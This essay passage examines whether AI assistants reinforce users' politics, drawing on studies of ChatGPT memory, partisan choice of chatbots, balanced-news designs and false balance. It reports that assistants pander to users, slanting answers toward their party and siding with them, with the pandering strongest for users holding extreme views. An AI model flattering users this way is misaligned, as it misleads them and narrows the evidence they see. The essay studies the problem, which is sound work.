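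Even a neutral question can get a slanted answer if the assistant remembers the user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states asked the same political questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off, just before the midterm elections. Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift was small and the analysis is preliminary, but users would find it hard to notice because it came from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

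### Do partisans choose different assistants?

People could still select a source by choosing an assistant that shares their politics, but so far Americans don't seem to do this much. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, by the market research firm EMI, reports that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the ranking of assistants was the same in both parties. EMI's *Who Knows Generative AI?* reports that 18 percent of Republicans and 15 percent of Democrats were familiar with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 19 percent of each were familiar with Claude. Grok also has few users. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever used Grok, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT.

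Differences between the parties also do not necessarily reflect political taste. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans, but the gap disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation. They studied whether people use AI, not which assistant they choose, but Sears and Freedman gave the same kind of explanation for the lopsided audience of the 1958 telethon.

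Partisans do choose differently when an assistant's politics are obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check headlines. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning one, compared with 75.4 percent of moderates and about 36 percent of conservatives. The 53-point gap between liberals and conservatives is much larger than any in the surveys, probably because the two chatbots differed in little besides their politics and sources, while real assistants also differ in price, ability and convenience.

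Political sorting among users could become self-reinforcing and make AI assistants partisan even if no company plans it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which people chose among four AI systems, with a reward for accuracy. Partisans differed in which systems they chose, and 71 percent of repeat choices went to the same system as before, though people may stay with an assistant out of habit or because it works well. The paper also simulates companies training on feedback from their own users. If conservatives gather at one company and liberals at another, each company's ratings come from a more one-sided group, and its model can drift toward that group's views. The simulation does not show that this is happening in the current market.

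### A balanced menu for people who distrust the news

Balanced information might put off the people who see the least of it. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who believe in conspiracy theories. The study's chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four alternative, and summarized the articles people picked rather than writing answers. Two of the alternative articles alleged a secret agenda, and the other two objected to climate alarmism.

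The researchers expected conspiracy believers to trust Infobot less, but they trusted it more. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| First study: strong belief in conspiracies generally (84 people) | 5.48 | 5.86 |
| First study: weak belief (93) | 4.39 | 4.05 |
| Second study: strong belief in climate conspiracies (23) | 5.54 | 6.09 |
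| Second study: weak belief (35) | 4.54 | 4.91 |

People with weak conspiracy beliefs rated their trust in the chatbot above the midpoint of 4 on average, but in the first study they were neutral about using it again. Dubey and colleagues suggest that some of them may prefer to avoid conspiracy material, while believers may be glad to see views they think the mainstream media ignore. If so, believers liked Infobot partly because it gave their side more space than they were used to, which is closer to a taste for agreement than for balance.

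Believers in the first study chose mainstream articles about as often as the other group did (55 percent of their picks, versus 57 percent). However, they spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles and one of the four alternative ones. They were also no more inclined than the other group to doubt that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged them much. The second study recruited people who believed in climate conspiracies, but a technical fault prevented the researchers from comparing what the two groups read.

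The ratings probably overstate how much people liked the chatbot. Participants had to read at least four summaries, and in the first study the researchers excluded anyone who read fewer or left within 20 seconds, so people who disliked Infobot were less likely to be counted. Everyone used it once, after reading that such chatbots offer a balanced selection. Most importantly, the studies had no one-sided chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear whether conspiracy believers liked the balance or would have liked any news source that was not a newspaper.

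### Opposing cases, second opinions and settings

An assistant could routinely include the strongest case against the user's view. This can add variety even though one model writes both sides, because the slant comes from the user's question, and the model's training data usually contain the arguments the user left out. This approach can't add arguments missing from the training data or correct a mistake that runs throughout the data. To have much effect, the opposing case would need more space than the caveats ChatGPT puts at the end of its answers.

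Users would probably leave this switched on for questions about health or money, judging by the usefulness ratings Leung and Urminsky report. Politics and family quarrels are harder, since people preferred an assistant that agreed with them on these topics to one that challenged them. But the challenging assistants objected throughout, whereas a broad answer also includes the user's side. Sharma, Liao and Xiao mention earlier designs that presented agreeable information first to reduce dissonance from the rest. An assistant could likewise start with what is right about the user's view.

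Consulting several models seems like a better source of variety, and their answers on politics can differ a lot. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the design studio Convovo, which made two models each name one candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok's model picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, OpenAI's picked the Democrat in 97 percent, and the two agreed less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, found that GPT usually wrote balanced text in response to neutral prompts, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text supporting only one position.

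But two models that disagree about candidates may still make the same factual mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same text. Suppose two assistants each get one question in five wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4 percent of questions, and the second would get right four fifths of the questions the first got wrong. If shared training gave their errors a correlation of 0.6, the share that both got wrong would be

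0.2² + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.136

or 13.6 percent. The second assistant would then get right only about a third of the questions the first got wrong.

Assistants also tend to side with the user, so a second one may only repeat the first one's slant. The preprint *AI Pandering* reports that political pandering emerges quickly in conversations with ChatGPT and is strongest for users with extreme views. A second opinion is more useful if users ask the assistant to argue the other side, or at least don't hint at their own view.

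Few people would do this regularly. Most of Jonas's participants did not check ChatGPT's answers elsewhere, even though they suspected it of sycophancy. Asking twice takes time, and an AI company has little reason to send its customers to a competitor. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes that a product could show several voices side by side, but says the benefits still need experimental confirmation. If one model writes all the voices, they add different arguments but not independent knowledge.

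Companies could also let users choose a style, such as one that always questions their assumptions. Like an opposing case, this changes what the model emphasizes rather than what it has learned. Its main weakness is that users have to want it. Sharma, Liao and Xiao note that designs meant to diversify what people read have often worked only for those already open to other views. In a small study by Leung and Urminsky, 84 percent of 101 people were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but people who are interested may not press it, or may turn it off after an unwelcome answer.

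Making broad answers the default would reach more people, because most would never change the setting. Many would probably tolerate it, as many of Levy's participants did when offered opposing outlets on Facebook. A company could still let users ask for a short or one-sided answer, for instance to prepare for a debate. Nobody in these studies used a broad assistant long enough to show how many people would change the setting.

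### When balance misleads

The most serious objection is that balance can make false claims look respectable. Infobot gave half of its headlines to alternative views of climate change, far more than the evidence for them warrants. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge the problem, using false claims about where Barack Obama was born as an example. Broader results would dilute the misinformation for people who search for the false claim, but would also show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

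The second group can easily be larger. Suppose one user in ten asks a question that assumes a false claim and gets only material supporting it, while the other nine get none. False material then makes up 10 percent of what users see on average. If the assistant gave both sides equal space in every answer, the figure would rise to 50 percent.

Giving both sides equal space is also slanted, in economists' sense of the word, when the evidence favors one side. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, so someone who asks only about the benefits misses the risks. Antibiotics don't help with colds, so someone who asks why they clear colds up faster needs to know that they don't, and perhaps why many people think they do, rather than the case for each side. An assistant should broaden an answer by adding relevant evidence that the question left out, and give each claim as much weight as the evidence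 supports.

This requires the company to judge what the evidence supports, and its customers will dispute that judgment on some political questions. The company may also lose some trust. Conspiracy believers rated Infobot highly when it gave their views equal space, and they might think much less of an assistant that mentioned those views only to refute them.
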